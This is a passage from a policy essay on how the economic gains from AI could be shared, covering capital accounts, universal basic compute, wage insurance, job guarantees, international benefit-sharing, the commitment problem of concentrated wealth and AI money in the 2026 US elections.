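Giving people capital spreads ownership only while they keep it. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply. A small number of investors came to control much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate holdings. The economist John Roemer designed a similar scheme in 1994, in which citizens could exchange company shares for coupons but never for cash.

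This conflicts with Anthropic's plan to let people withdraw money to retrain. A translator who spent a $20,000 account on a nursing course might be making a good choice, but would give up the $1,000 a year the account paid. If AI then took over nursing work too, they would have neither a nurse's wages nor the income from the account. A government could allow withdrawals from part of each account and lock the rest. It would also have to stop people from borrowing against the locked part, or lenders would collect the income instead.

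### Computing power and permits

Altman suggested in 2024 that universal basic compute might suit the future better than a basic income. Everyone would get a share of an advanced AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research.

A right to computing power is most valuable when chips are scarce, which is also when chip owners collect the most rent. In the translation example, $1,000 of computing power is enough to translate 100 contracts. If many developers compete and a translation sells for $10, an unemployed translator can use the grant to make at most $1,000 in sales, and must find the customers. If chips are scarce and a translation sells for $99, the same computing power brings in $9,900.

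Many people would not be able to use all of a grant of computing power themselves. Someone with no business to run might need $200 worth of AI a year for letters and homework. If the law forbids selling the rest, a grant that costs the government $1,000 is worth only $200 to that person. If the law allows resale, most people would probably sell to a broker, and the grant would become a cash payment, minus a fee, that varies from month to month.

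A fixed quantity of AI output would also lose its value quickly. In late 2022, 50 million tokens from a GPT-3.5-level model cost $1,000. Two years later, they cost $3.50. A fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value better, because its owner would get more computing power as the total grew.

One advantage of giving people computing power instead of cash is that it guarantees access. If developers reserved their best systems for large customers, ordinary people might not be able to buy access to them. OpenAI's April policy paper sets a lower goal than access to the best systems. As quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it says that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", only on AI that is useful and affordable.

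State-issued permits give people a claim on computing power without requiring them to use it. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, governments would auction permits for chips and robots and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". If the United States sold permits for 10 million chips a year at $10,000 each, it would raise $100 billion, or $292 per person. If it gave the permits to the public instead, people would sell them to chip buyers for about the same amount. Permits are therefore mainly a way to fund a basic income. Unless owners had to renew their permits, the dividend would shrink if companies stopped building new machines, even if the old ones were still earning large profits.

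### Protecting people's work and wages

Unlike the options so far, which go to everyone, wage insurance goes only to people who have lost a job and taken a lower-paid one. The United States tried it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Those aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 could receive half the difference from their old wage, up to $10,000 over two years. An eligible translator who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would have reached that limit after one year.

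Hyman and colleagues (2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify for the programme with those slightly too young. The eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years. According to Anthropic's summary, the insurance paid for itself because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. People displaced by AI may also have fewer jobs to move to than people displaced by imports.

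Another approach is to pay employers to keep their staff. Anthropic recommends tax credits over several years for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. The main problem is that the government also pays for workers who were never at risk. Suppose a firm with 100 employees plans to dismiss 10, but dismisses only five when offered a credit of $5,000 for each person it keeps. The government pays $475,000 to save five jobs, or $95,000 a job. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. A narrower change would be to give spending on training the same favourable tax treatment as spending on equipment. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose argument Anthropic cites, thinks the US tax code is biased towards physical capital.

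Wage insurance and retention credits don't help graduates looking for a first job, the group AI seems to have hurt first. These graduates have no previous wage to insure and no employer to retain them. Anthropic's plan for a deeper downturn does cover them, with monthly payments to people who still haven't found work after a period of searching.

#### Shorter weeks and guaranteed jobs

Employers could also share the remaining work among all their current staff. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week for $60,000 a year each, and AI takes over a fifth of their work. The firm can dismiss 20 of them, which saves $1.2 million a year, or it can put everyone on a 32-hour week. If hourly pay stays the same, each person loses $12,000 a year. If yearly pay stays the same, each person works eight fewer hours a week for the same money, and the firm saves nothing on wages.

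A firm has little reason to shorten hours without cutting pay if its competitors don't, so supporters often want a law requiring it. France cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, with little loss of pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that workers who had been on 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs. Higher hourly costs gave employers a reason to cut staff, and with AI they would also be a reason to automate more. A state can avoid this by topping up the pay of people on reduced hours, as Germany does in recessions, but then taxpayers bear the cost.

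The state can also offer jobs to people who have been out of work for a long time. In Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town, a pilot guaranteed work to anyone who had been unemployed for more than nine months, and almost everyone accepted. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports that employment rose by about 555 days per eligible worker over the programme, with no sign that private jobs disappeared. Participants also gained social contact, a structure to their day and a sense of being recognised, which cash alone doesn't reliably provide. The net public cost was about €220 a month per participant, far less than the German basic income, mainly because the jobs reduced benefit payments and brought in some revenue. But it might be harder to find useful work for a tenth of a country than for one town's long-term unemployed.

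### Steering AI towards assisting workers

A government could also try to influence which AI systems companies build. Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that companies, researchers and tax laws all put too much weight on imitating people and too little on extending what people can do. In 2023 Acemoglu and his fellow economists David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed funding research on tools that make workers more capable. One such tool would be software that lets a nurse safely make decisions that used to require a doctor. They also proposed taxing labour and equipment equally and setting up a government centre of AI expertise.

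Steering AI toward assisting workers rather than automating their tasks would be the cheapest option if it worked, because people would go on earning their share as wages. American payroll data offer some support, since young people's employment fell where people mainly used AI to automate tasks but not where they used it for assistance.

The objection to subsidizing tools that assist workers rather than replace them is that officials can't tell in advance which tools those are. The assistant that helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems an hour would let a company with 115 agents and a fixed number of calls manage with only 100. If better service brought in more calls, the company might keep all 115 or hire more. The same software could therefore assist workers in one company and replace them in another. Even developers, who know much more about it than officials do, have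 trouble predicting which will happen. A subsidy would also encourage companies to describe every product as assisting workers.

The objection is strongest against rules that require officials to approve or subsidise particular products. It doesn't apply to taxing labour and equipment equally, because officials don't have to classify products. Governments can also choose tools for their own schools and hospitals and track the effects on staff. Anthropic's *Economic Research* says the evidence on AI in workplaces is so far observational and short-term, and warns that incentives to assist workers will be "poorly informed" without field experiments. Even good steering could only delay the problem if AI alone eventually does every task better than a person using AI.

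### Which form suits which amount of displacement

The case for helping only displaced workers weakens as their number grows. The table shows the $342 billion divided among them at three levels of displacement, in a labour force of 170 million.

| Share of workers displaced | Paid equally to everyone | Paid only to displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,000 each | $67,000 each |
| 20% | $1,000 each | $10,100 each |
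| 90% | $1,000 each | $2,200 each |

If displacement is mild, wage insurance and help with finding work are the best use of the money. They would cost a fraction of the $342 billion, and the government could put the rest into capital accounts, which need time to grow. Steering is also most useful while people still do most of the work. A full basic income would spend most of its budget on people who hadn't lost anything.

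If job displacement were severe but incomplete, there would be too few good jobs for wage insurance to help much, and new capital accounts would still be small. People would need cash quickly. Longer unemployment benefits could provide it through an existing system. According to research that Anthropic cites, they did little to discourage people from looking for work in the last two American recessions. Anthropic suggests that payments should move towards the same amount for everyone as unemployment drags on, because it gets harder to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former clerk after several years. Guaranteed jobs would suit people who want to work but can't find a job. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every firm.

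If AI could do nearly all work, proving that it had displaced someone would be pointless, and tying income to a job could do harm by excluding most people. The choice would then be between a basic income and basic capital. Growiec and colleagues rank basic capital first because it is the only transfer they review that changes who owns the machines. They rank a basic income funded by permits or taxes on capital close behind, and one funded by the other taxes they review lower. They do not rank universal basic compute.

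Cash payments and capital grants differ more in durability than in amount. Suppose all income comes from capital and is as unequal as American wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. If the public received half of all capital in equal, locked holdings, the Gini would fall to about 0.38. A 50% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would lower it to the same figure. But a government could reverse the tax in a single budget, while reversing the grant would mean taking property from every household.

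## How could gains reach people in other countries?

Most current proposals for sharing AI's gains would pay only people in the country that collects the money. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and South Korea's would pay for Korean programmes. But the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's Charter and the New Delhi declaration all promise benefits to humanity. If the $350 billion a year that Sanders's office expects from the fund were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43 instead of the $1,023 planned for each American.

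Benefit-sharing is the deliberate transfer of money, technology or access from the countries and firms that lead in AI to others. The case for it depends on whether countries that only buy AI would gain from the technology without such transfers.

### When the jobs are at home and the profits are abroad

Suppose an AI developer in one country, Northland, sells its services in another, Southland. Office workers in Southland earn $10 billion a year doing bookkeeping, translation and customer service for local firms, and pay 20% of that in tax. The developer offers to do all this work for $6 billion, and its running costs in Northland are $1 billion. Southland's firms accept, and competition makes them pass the $4 billion saving on to their customers. The displaced workers find other jobs that pay $5 billion in total.

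| | Before AI | AI costs $6 billion | AI costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southland workers' wages | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Southland customers' saving | $0 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Total for Southland | $10 billion | $9 billion | $13 billion |
| Southland's tax on those wages | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Northland developer's profit | $0 | $5 billion | $1 billion |

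At the higher price, the two countries together gain $4 billion, but Southland loses $1 billion. If Northland also taxes profits at 20%, its government gains the $1 billion in tax that Southland's government loses. Competition from rival developers might force the first developer to charge the lower price. Southland would then be $3 billion better off, even though its government would still have less tax revenue.

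Southland gains if its displaced workers earn more in their new jobs than the country pays for AI. If their new wages total $5 billion, it gains at any price below that, but if nobody found another job, it would lose even at $2 billion. Southland would also do better if its people owned part of the developer. Norway's fund, for example, returns some of the profit from foreign AI to Norwegians, but poor countries have little savings to invest this way.

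The result is worse for a country whose workers serve customers abroad. If Southland's office workers had been answering calls for firms in Northland, Northland's customers would also get the saving, and Southland would lose $5 billion no matter how cheap AI became. India and the Philippines have large industries of this kind. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites one major freelance platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But some other studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing, and others find no measurable effect.

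AI can also do work that nobody was doing before, so no one loses wages. In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for an hour a week gained nearly a full year of learning in eight months, and it cost about $5 per pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560. Such uses matter most where teachers, doctors and farm advisers are scarce, and they are the main reason the World Bank is optimistic about AI in poorer countries.

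### Gaps in exposure, use and computing power

AI can take over a smaller share of jobs in poor countries because more people there do manual work. A World Bank report estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. The report's foreword gives the shares as "less than a tenth" and "more than a third", so the roughly threefold difference is more reliable than the shares themselves. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones.

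Poor countries will see those gains only if people there use AI, and a much smaller share of them do than in rich countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts usage at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and reports that the gap is still widening. Figures in *The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme, imply that roughly 12% of people in developing countries use AI, compared with about 26% elsewhere. Developing countries still have nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users because most of the world's people live there.

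The poorest countries are much further behind than these averages suggest. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, but only 27% in low-income countries. Together, these figures suggest that about 230 of every 1,000 people in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, and about two of every 1,000 in low-income countries. Use has grown since then, and the figures leave out other chatbots.

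Low- and middle-income countries have more than 80% of the world's people but only 23% of its data centre capacity. Developing countries do supply about half of the world's exports of AI-related hardware and components, though most of these come from a few countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect differences in countries' preparation for AI and access to it to affect growth. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated that AI could increase growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, add that a higher cost of capital may hurt poorer countries at first, before they have adopted much AI. They describe the divergence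 as temporary but say it could last a long time.

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises yearly potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies still grow faster, but they catch up much more slowly. The ratio of an advanced economy's size to a developing one's would halve in about 56 years, compared with about 25 at the old rates.

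In June, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warned that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries" if poorer ones lack the right conditions (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026). In August, he called AI a lifeline for poorer countries.

### Sharing the money

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, combines three pillars: redistributing the money AI makes, transferring technology and helping countries build the capacity to use it, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Redistribution is the most flexible, because people can spend money on whatever they need most, but it is also the hardest to get governments to agree to.

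The simplest method would be for countries to tax their AI companies and increase foreign aid, but countries have a poor record of keeping aid promises. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Unlike most AI pledges, the target is numerical and easy to check, but countries that miss it face no penalty.

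#### A global fund

Dennis and colleagues also discuss an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across countries. Like Sanders's fund, it would pay out the most if AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income. If it held 5% of the AI businesses that Sanders's bill covers, it would be worth about $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $35 billion, about a sixth of all official aid in 2024. That is about $5 for each person in low- and middle-income countries, or $50 each if it all went to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

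Governments would also have to agree on how to divide the money. If about 190 countries received equal shares of the $35 billion, each would get $184 million. That is about $18,000 for each person in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of some 10,000 people, and 13 cents for each person in India. Dividing the money by population would avoid this disparity, but would send large sums to governments that might not pass them on. Paying people directly would bypass those governments, but they might object to outsiders deciding how to spend so much money in their countries.

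The law of the sea is a useful precedent because it includes a payment formula. Under Article 82 of the 1982 UN convention, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay part of their value to an international authority. The authority then distributes the money to other member countries, with particular attention to the poorest. The rate is zero for the first five years of production and 1% in the sixth, then rises by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth, where it stays. A country extracting $1 billion of oil a year from a site would owe $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth.

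No country has yet paid anything under this rule, because none has reached the sixth year of production at such a site. The convention also calls minerals in the deep seabed beyond any country's shelf the "common heritage of mankind". The same authority is supposed to share the revenue from mining them, but there has been no commercial mining and so no revenue to share. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

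The seabed rules show that governments can agree on a precise formula when the revenue is far off and nobody knows who will earn it. The windfall clause relies on commitments made under the same conditions. But the United States, the country best placed to earn the seabed revenue, stayed outside the agreement, and an AI fund without US participation would miss most of the leading developers.

Funds with a narrower purpose have done much more. The Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has paid for treatment for millions of people. But it depends on donors. In November 2025 it asked them for $18 billion to cover three years and initially received pledges of about $11 billion. A fund that owned shares would not have to keep asking donors for money, which is a strong argument for giving it assets at the start.

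#### Taxing AI where people use it

Southland could tax the AI services its own firms buy, without waiting for help from Northland. If those firms spend $6 billion on AI, the tax rate would have to be nearly 17% to recover the $1 billion of lost tax. Kenya's tax on foreign digital companies works out at 3% of their sales there, and the same rate would raise only $180 million in Southland.

As with a tax on chips, the foreign seller would bear most of the cost only if it was earning a large economic rent, which is also when Southland most needs the money. Otherwise, customers in Southland would pay most of it. The global minimum tax doesn't raise this kind of revenue for the country where the customers are.

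The main obstacle to taxing foreign companies is retaliation. India abolished its 6% levy on foreign online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with the United States. A group of countries would be harder to punish than one. UN members are negotiating a tax convention, due in 2027, and a separate agreement on taxing services sold across borders. The United States withdrew from those negotiations in February 2025.

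### Sharing the technology

Rich countries find it easier to promise technology than money. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports how two officials from India's AI programme explained the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. They argued that wider access to computing power, data and ways to deploy AI would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers".

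The AI Impact Summit declaration describes the Charter's aims as promoting access to basic AI resources, supporting local innovation and making AI systems more resilient. It commits no money or computing power to the Charter and doesn't name anyone who must provide them. A companion project, the Global AI Impact Commons, is meant to help countries copy successful uses of AI from each other. It is also voluntary, but it could still be useful because copying a cheap tutor like Rori doesn't require a rich country to give anything up.

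Two months before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed that signatories commit to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), culturally representative data and responsible licences. It also proposed that India host a first hub to give partner countries computing credits and train their developers. The final declaration contains no such commitment, only a statement that open-source applications can help "where appropriate".

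The law of the sea is a discouraging precedent for requiring AI companies to share their technology with other countries. The 1982 convention originally required seabed mining companies to sell their technology to the international authority and to developing countries on fair commercial terms. Industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement meant to persuade them to join removed the requirement. AI companies would probably resist a similar requirement at least as strongly, because their technology is most of what they own.

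#### Lower prices for poorer users

A standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. Dennis and colleagues calculated that this was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. They suggested charging less there, as streaming services do, and noted that no leading developer had tried it. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5.

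Korinek and Schnidman's case for charging poorer customers less applies across borders too, but developers have to stop rich customers from buying at the poor country's price, which they can do by hiding their location with a virtual private network. A limited plan reduces this problem because fewer rich customers want it, but it gives poorer users a weaker product.

HIV drugs are the best-known example of lowering prices for poor countries. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. After negotiations with the UN, the large drug companies offered some African countries discounts that cut the price to roughly $1,000, still more than most patients earned in a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350. Competition among generic manufacturers has since reduced the price of the standard treatment to less than $50.

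Discounts therefore helped, but competition helped far more. The closest equivalent for AI is an open-weight model, which any company can run and sell at close to cost. Such a model would move Southland towards the $2 billion column of the table. Drug companies also share technology while keeping some control over it. Through the Medicines Patent Pool, they license patents to generic manufacturers, which can then sell the drugs in specified countries. The Oxford initiative suggests similar pools for important AI techniques.

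The comparison with drugs is limited because each use of AI needs chips and electricity, whereas copying the formula is most of the work of supplying a drug. If chips are scarce, rich countries may buy them first, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme to share those vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about half that.

#### Electricity, languages and skills

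AI also works less well outside the places it was built for. The World Bank describes a medical tool, trained on data from rich countries, that recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped only those that were already doing well. Access alone can therefore increase inequality within a country, even as it helps that country catch up with richer ones.

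Capacity-building is meant to fix this by paying for electricity, internet connections, training and data in local languages. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet access. Spending on these basics is useful even if AI turns out to matter less than people expect. It is also cheap compared with what the AI industry spends. At Rori's cost of $5 a pupil, tutoring 100 million children would cost $500 million, while five American companies are expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Rori's results might not hold up at that scale, but a lack of money is not the main reason nobody has tried.

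### A duty or a bargaining tool?

Supporters of benefit-sharing disagree about why rich countries should do it. Those who see it as a duty can point to the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. They can also argue that people in poor countries helped to build AI. Kenyan workers who labelled data for leading models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the term itself, arguing that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that calling the profits "benefits" seems to deny their "extractive roots".

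*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats benefits mainly as something the United States could trade. For example, it proposes that the United States could give allies monitored access to its best models if they agreed to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and gained allies and customers. The essay also supports sharing for the sake of equality, but a government is more likely to pay for something that serves its own interests.

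The two approaches would send money to different places. A duty to the poor would favour a country such as Malawi, which has almost nothing an AI power needs. A bargain would favour Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, or a rival such as China, whose restraint would be valuable. India could do well under either, since it has many poor people and is one of the largest markets for AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij want to find out whether such countries could use their bargaining power on behalf of others.

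They also warn that bargaining may strengthen the countries that are already ahead. Poorer countries might have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers and accept political conditions from whichever they chose. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main risks of benefit-sharing for the same reason. The objection is serious for access that a supplier can switch off, but weaker for shares or cash a country has already received.

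Both sides also have to believe that a bargain will last. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests treaties, inspections and having a third party hold valuable assets that a country would lose if it broke the agreement. It concedes that these might stop working if one country became so powerful that it could break any promise without serious consequences. A poor country would therefore do better to ask for assets now than for a share of profits later.

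### Wide access and safety

Some ways of sharing AI would make it more dangerous. A model that can help design medicines may also help someone design a biological weapon, and once developers release its weights, they can't take them back. Dennis and colleagues add that giving more countries the means to build advanced AI could create more competitors, who might cut back on safety tests to keep up. The harm could be worst in poor countries, which have the fewest resources to deal with an epidemic or a cyberattack.

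The usual proposal is to let people in other countries use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, watches for misuse and blocks dangerous requests. This control makes sharing the model safer, but it also leaves users dependent on the supplier. If one country's health service runs on a model in another country, the second country can threaten to cut it off. The World Bank advises countries to buy from suppliers in several countries and to build systems in which one model can replace another. That reduces the risk from any single supplier, but not the risk that all of them decide together to cut off access.

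Access and safety conflict most for the most capable general models. A phone program that helps farmers recognise diseased leaves, or one that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, is of little use to an attacker. Electricity, internet connections and cash don't pose this proliferation risk. Countries could therefore start on much of the first two Oxford pillars before settling the third.

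Governments have given safety less prominence as access to AI has become a higher priority. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the international AI summits shifted their focus from extreme risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to adoption and development in New Delhi. Countries that had little say in the earlier talks had good reason to welcome the change. If these countries could help write the safety rules in return for access to the strongest models, they would have more reason to follow the rules and less reason to see the rules as an excuse to keep AI from them.

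## Would the promises survive a concentration of wealth and power?

People who promise to share AI's gains may be powerful enough to break that promise by the time it comes due. Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose the owners of a country's machines promise households $20 billion a year. While people still do most of the work, a general strike would cost the owners $30 billion, so paying is cheaper than refusing. Once machines do nine-tenths of that work, the same strike would cost $3 billion, and the owners would save $17 billion by breaking the promise.

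The owners may have been sincere at the start. A court or an elected government could still make them pay, so the problem is much more serious if AI also weakens those institutions. But a company can escape a promise without extreme power. OpenAI got out of its profit cap because it needed investors' money and nobody with the right to object did so.

### The argument for sharing before power shifts

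Huang and Manning, in *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, argue that AI would weaken the public's hold on government as well as on employers. Sam Manning studies AI's economic effects at the research centre GovAI. Saffron Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which published an earlier version of the argument, and also works at Anthropic. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Owners can make profits without a large workforce, so workers can no longer win concessions by refusing to work.
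2. Governments stop depending on workers for tax, and citizens become "passive recipients or clients".
3. Owners use their wealth to influence politics and change the rules on taxation.
4. When the public finally needs large transfers, it is too weak to get them.

Huang and Manning conclude that people should get assets, skills and access to AI before wealth and power become concentrated. They would even count a basic income as predistribution if it started early enough for people to invest the money in themselves. The windfall clause is their main example of acting too late, because a company owes large sums under it only after capturing an enormous share of world output.

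The ownership part of this plan fits the argument better than the skills part. If AI could do nearly all work, knowing how to use it wouldn't restore anyone's bargaining power, but shares would still pay an income.

### Why elites have given up power before

The best-known theory of this kind of commitment is about voting rights. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why the rich of nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, knowing that the new voters would support higher taxes. They argue that the rich feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with money alone, because payments today "do not ensure future transfers".

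Suppose a revolution would be worth $50 billion to the poor, but they can organise one in only one year out of ten. If the rich pay them $10 billion that year, it won't be enough to stop them, and the poor won't believe a promise of $10 billion in each of the next nine years because the danger to the rich will have passed. If the poor get the vote, the promise becomes believable because they can set taxes themselves, even in years when they can't revolt. They can then tax the rich by $10 billion every year, or $100 billion over the decade.

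History gives the theory some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* raises the objection that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. The economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson suggest that elites may choose not to build a tax system that others could later use against them. If so, a government that wants to tax AI's owners one day should learn to value and track their assets well before it needs the money.

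The theory is partly reassuring about AI, because people in democracies already have the vote and don't need to win it from AI's owners. But it is also worrying, because fear of unrest helped people win the vote, and that fear would fade if the state no longer needed them as workers, soldiers or police.

The GI Bill of 1944, which Huang and Manning cite as successful predistribution, fits this reading. It gave American veterans education and loans for homes and businesses when the country depended on its soldiers. In 1932, when the country was not at war, the army had driven out veterans who marched on Washington to demand early payment of a bonus.

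### Do rulers share when they don't need workers?

Oil states are the closest real example of governments that can do without their citizens' work or taxes. Norway, which Huang and Manning use as their model, taxes oil profits at 78% and saves the proceeds for the public. In Equatorial Guinea, oil raised average income to one of the highest levels in Africa, yet about three-quarters of the population was below the national poverty line in 2006. The same president has ruled the country since 1979. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, which suggests that a country's institutions at the time of the windfall matter a great deal.

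It is less clear whether oil itself weakens democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them less democratic.

The Gulf monarchies are a partial counterexample to Huang and Manning, because their rulers share a lot of oil money with citizens who have little power to demand it. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and pay. In 2020, after the oil price fell, it ended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees and tripled its sales tax. This closely matches what Acemoglu and Robinson would predict for transfers without political rights. The foreign workers who do much of the region's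 labour get few of these benefits.

#### Welfare states among great fortunes

Great inequality of wealth has not always stopped governments from redistributing. Before the First World War, the richest 1% of Britons owned roughly two-thirds of the country's wealth, and about 40% of men and all women couldn't vote in national elections. Parliament still introduced old-age pensions in 1908. When the House of Lords, full of landowners, rejected a budget that taxed the rich more heavily, it lost its veto over such laws within two years.

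The United States in the 1930s is an even more relevant case. Huang and Manning think the welfare state could fail entirely if 15% of people lost their jobs or saw their wages fall while the returns went to AI's owners. Unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and although unemployed people couldn't strike, they could still vote. Congress responded by creating federal pensions and unemployment insurance in 1935. It also raised the top income tax rate from 25% in 1931 to 79% in 1936.

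An important limit of these examples is that employers and armies in both countries still needed ordinary people. Pensioners are a better test, because they pay less tax than workers and can't strike. Britain froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 but kept guaranteeing pensioners a rise of at least 2.5% a year. Pensioners' high turnout probably helped. But younger voters also expect to retire one day, and they may be less generous to people whose jobs disappeared.

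The argument about taxes is harder to dismiss. In the earlier example of a country that taxes labour at 30% and capital at 15%, workers pay three-quarters of the revenue when labour's share of income is 60%. If that share fell to 10%, they would pay 18% of it. The government would then have more reason to worry about AI's owners leaving than about voters' complaints.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

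American politics provides some early evidence on whether AI wealth turns into influence. AI companies and their investors fund super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections.

The money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has had substantial support from Anthropic, though the company barred it from spending the donations on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Meta and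 Google fund other groups (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In November, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

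*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The groups can still advertise high success rates because they also support candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main cryptocurrency network's candidates won all 74 races in which it backed likely winners, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Backing likely winners may still be useful to an industry, since it can make future lawmakers grateful or nervous.

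#### California's billionaire tax

The result was very different when voters decided directly on a large tax. California's Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% tax on most of their wealth (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, and the measure failed (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Voters also approved a measure that makes such a tax much harder to pass in future (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

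The opponents' campaign cost almost five times as much as all the AI super PACs' spending on Congress, but only as much as the tax would have taken from a single fortune of about $7.6 billion. Wealthy people have good reason to spend far more when their own assets are at stake, so the AI industry's losses in November are a poor guide to how it would fare against a measure like S. 4825, especially since the two AI networks were fighting over safety rules rather than who gets the profits.

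Money didn't necessarily decide the California vote. The tax divided Democrats. Opponents warned that rich people would leave the state, and some voters may have found that convincing on its merits.

### What voters say they want

Polls suggest that many Americans would support public ownership, at least before a campaign against it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which had no outside sponsor, questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Senator Sanders introduced S. 4825. Of these, 849 read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% of them were in favour. Among the other 841, who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, support was 64%.

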